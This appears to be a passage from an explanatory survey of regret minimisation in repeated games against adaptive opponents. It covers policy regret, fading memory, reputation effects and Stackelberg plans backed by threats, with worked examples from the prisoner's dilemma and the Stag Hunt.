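A follower that looks back only one round can still be influenced by what the leader did much earlier. Suppose it plays Left whenever, in the previous round, the leader played Up or the follower itself played Left. After a single Up, it plays Left forever, because each Left leads to another. The block method does not cover this follower, since its response depends on more than the leader's last few actions.

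In *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games*, Blocki, Datta and colleagues (2013) therefore consider opponents who forget everything at regular intervals. Their example is a hospital that audits how temporary employees use patient records. Each employee adapts to the audits during their stay, and the next one starts with no memory of earlier audits. The hospital's regret is the difference between its payoff and what the best alternative strategy would have earned, assuming the opponent would have responded only to events since the last reset. In games where payoffs also depend on recent outcomes, even this regret is hard to minimise efficiently.

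### Comparison with strategies that react

The benchmark in policy regret is a fixed action or commitment, but a leader facing a follower with memory may do better with a strategy that itself depends on history. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, define repeated policy regret to allow for this. Let W(σ, φ) be a player's expected total payoff when it follows strategy σ and its opponents follow φ, where both strategies can respond to everything that has happened. If the player actually used π, its repeated policy regret is

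max over σ of W(σ, φ) − W(π, φ).

The maximum runs over a chosen class of strategies, which may change over time. The players move simultaneously, and the definition applies to each of them.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with this prisoner's dilemma.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| **Defect** | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

If both players have low external regret, they end up defecting and earn 0.2 each per round. If both play tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, they earn 0.6 each. Each then has an external regret of 0.4 per round, because defecting would have earned 1 against the moves the other player actually made. But a player who defected forever against tit-for-tat would earn 1 once and 0.2 in every later round, and one who alternated between defecting and cooperating would average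 0.5. Tit-for-tat therefore has sublinear repeated policy regret against itself. Constant defection also has sublinear repeated policy regret against an opponent who always defects, so low repeated policy regret allows cooperation but doesn't ensure it.

Repeated policy regret can be sublinear only if the comparison strategy changes slowly over time and neither it nor the opponents have perfect recall. Since a short memory window is not enough, Liu and colleagues require memory to fade. If two histories agree on their last L rounds, the probability of any action after one history must be at least 1 − γ^(L+1) times its probability after the other, for some γ below 1.

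They give three algorithms:

- **Optimisation oracle.** This algorithm assumes access to a routine that can solve difficult non-convex problems. It needs little beyond the conditions above, but the routine may be impractical.
- **Local regret.** This algorithm minimises a simpler measure that changes the player's strategy in one round at a time. The problem then becomes linear in the strategy for each round, and gradient descent can solve it.
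- **Slowly changing opponents.** This algorithm treats the last M rounds as the state of a larger game and chooses how often each combination of history and actions should occur. The expected payoff is linear in these frequencies. Every player must keep some minimum probability on every action, and reducing average regret to ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds, multiplied by how much the opponents' and comparison strategies change in total.

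The guarantee for local regret covers only players who hardly react to history. With two players, it requires γ to be at most 1/8. If each has two actions and plays one of them half the time after some history, the probability of that action must stay between 44% and 56% after every other history. Tit-for-tat doesn't qualify, because it switches an action's probability between 0 and 100%. At γ = 1/8, reducing the error from forgotten rounds below 0.01 also requires a memory of nine rounds, which multiplies the rest of the bound by about a million.

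Liu and colleagues tested the local method in a Stag Hunt, where two hunters get 1 each if both hunt stag and 0.5 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0.1 and the hare hunter 0.8. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, but in a single round hunting stag is the better choice only if the other hunter does so with probability above 2/3. In 10,000 runs from random starting strategies, with memories of one to three rounds, the method helped the players reach the better equilibrium. This is evidence that the method can help players choose between equilibria that already exist in a single round. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is harder because it requires a credible response to defection.

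### Memory in partially observed games

The T^(2/3) rate for a leader that sees only its own payoffs comes from followers whose behaviour may change arbitrarily over time. If the follower's reaction rule is fixed and the leader can model it, √T is possible again. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) proves this for games played in episodes of H steps, where actions change a hidden state and each player sees only signals of it. The follower's behaviour in an episode depends on the leader's current policy and its previous m − 1 policies, and similar policies must lead to similar responses.

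In each stage, the leader fits a joint model of the game and the opponent, then picks the policy with the highest payoff under any model that fits the data well. It uses this policy for m − 1 warm-up episodes, whose data it discards, and then for up to 2 episodes in the first stage, 4 in the second, 8 in the third and so on. In a million episodes, at most 21 stages can run to their full length, so the warm-ups take up little of the game. A stage ends early if its data contradict the model used to choose the policy. Without this check, the leader could use a bad policy for a constant share of the game.

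Policy regret is then of order √T for a fixed game, up to logarithmic factors. A matching lower bound holds even if the opponent has no memory and the signals reveal the state. With five states, two actions and three possible signals per player, and ten steps per episode, the upper bound's factor for model complexity is about 9,000 even if one step's signals are enough to identify the dynamics, so the upper bound is uninformative for at least the first 9,000 episodes.

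### Reputation without visible commitment

So far, memory has mostly made the leader's task harder, but it can also replace commitment. In the simultaneous Up/Down game, the leader earns only 2 because it cannot credibly promise to play Down. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) considers a long-lived player who meets a new opponent each round. Each opponent sees all past play and believes there is some chance, however small, that the long-lived player always plays its best pure commitment.

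Suppose the followers initially believe there is a 1% chance that the leader always plays Down. A follower plays Left only if it expects Down with probability at most 1/2. If the leader then plays Down, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability that it always does. After six such rounds, this probability is at least 64%, and every later follower plays Right as long as the leader keeps playing Down.

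A leader that imitates the committed type therefore earns 1 in at most six rounds and 3 in all the others. If it values each round at 0.99 times the one before, its discounted average payoff is at least 2.88. With a factor of 0.999, the average is at least 2.99. The leader must earn at least this much in any Nash equilibrium, because it could always imitate the committed type. As it becomes more patient, the bound approaches 3, its payoff from the best pure commitment, which is less than the 3.5 available from a mixed one. Only the followers learn in this setting, because the leader already knows the game.

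The result needs adjusting when followers can't observe what the leader would have done. For example, customers who stay away from a restaurant don't taste its food, so good cooking can't change their minds.

Followers do not need long memories for reputation to work. In *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022), each follower sees only how many times the leader took each action in the last K rounds, and the main result holds for every K. Short memories can also improve the leader's behaviour. In the paper's model of a seller and its customers, the seller takes its highest action in almost all rounds of every equilibrium if and only if K is below a cutoff. A likely reason is that one lapse stands out more in a short record.

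### Committing to a plan with threats

A leader whose commitments are binding can commit to a plan for the whole repeated game, including how it will react to the follower's moves. *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns, 2024) studies this case with a follower who knows the plan and maximises its own total payoff.

The example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. In a single round, the leader can do no better than defect. Over 100 rounds, threats let the leader earn more than it would by always defecting.

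| Leader's plan | Leader's total | Follower's total |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 100 | 100 |
| Cooperate until the follower defects, then always defect | 297 | 302 |
| Defect for 50 rounds, then cooperate for 50, but always defect once the follower has defected | 397 | 152 |

Under the last plan, the follower cooperates for 50 rounds while earning nothing, because the later rounds are worth more than the 100 it would get by refusing. Under both plans with threats, it defects only in the final round, when the leader can no longer punish it.

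A linear program chooses how often each pair of actions should occur to maximise the leader's average payoff, provided the follower averages at least its threat value, the lowest payoff to which the leader can hold it. In this game the threat value is 1. In the best mix, both players cooperate in a third of the rounds and the leader defects against a cooperating follower in the rest, which earns the leader about 4.33 per round. The leader schedules the follower's worst rounds first and its best ones last, so the follower always has more to gain by continuing. The leader's average comes within order 1/T of the linear program's maximum, but with a constant that can grow exponentially with the number of actions. A version based on random sampling avoids this growth but converges more slowly, at a rate of T^(−1/4).

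Threats do not always help the leader. In the Up/Down game, the leader can hold the follower's payoff to 1/2, but the linear program still gives the leader 3.5, the same as the best commitment for one round.

The follower must also be able to compute its best response to the plan. This is NP-hard for some simple plans, but a follower facing one of Collina and colleagues' plans can quickly check that obeying it is optimal.

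The leader needs to know the follower's payoffs to design such a plan. Collina and colleagues construct two games that look the same to an uninformed leader and show that no algorithm can secure much more than half the single-round Stackelberg value in both. If an algorithm did better, the follower in one game would gain by playing as if it were in the other.
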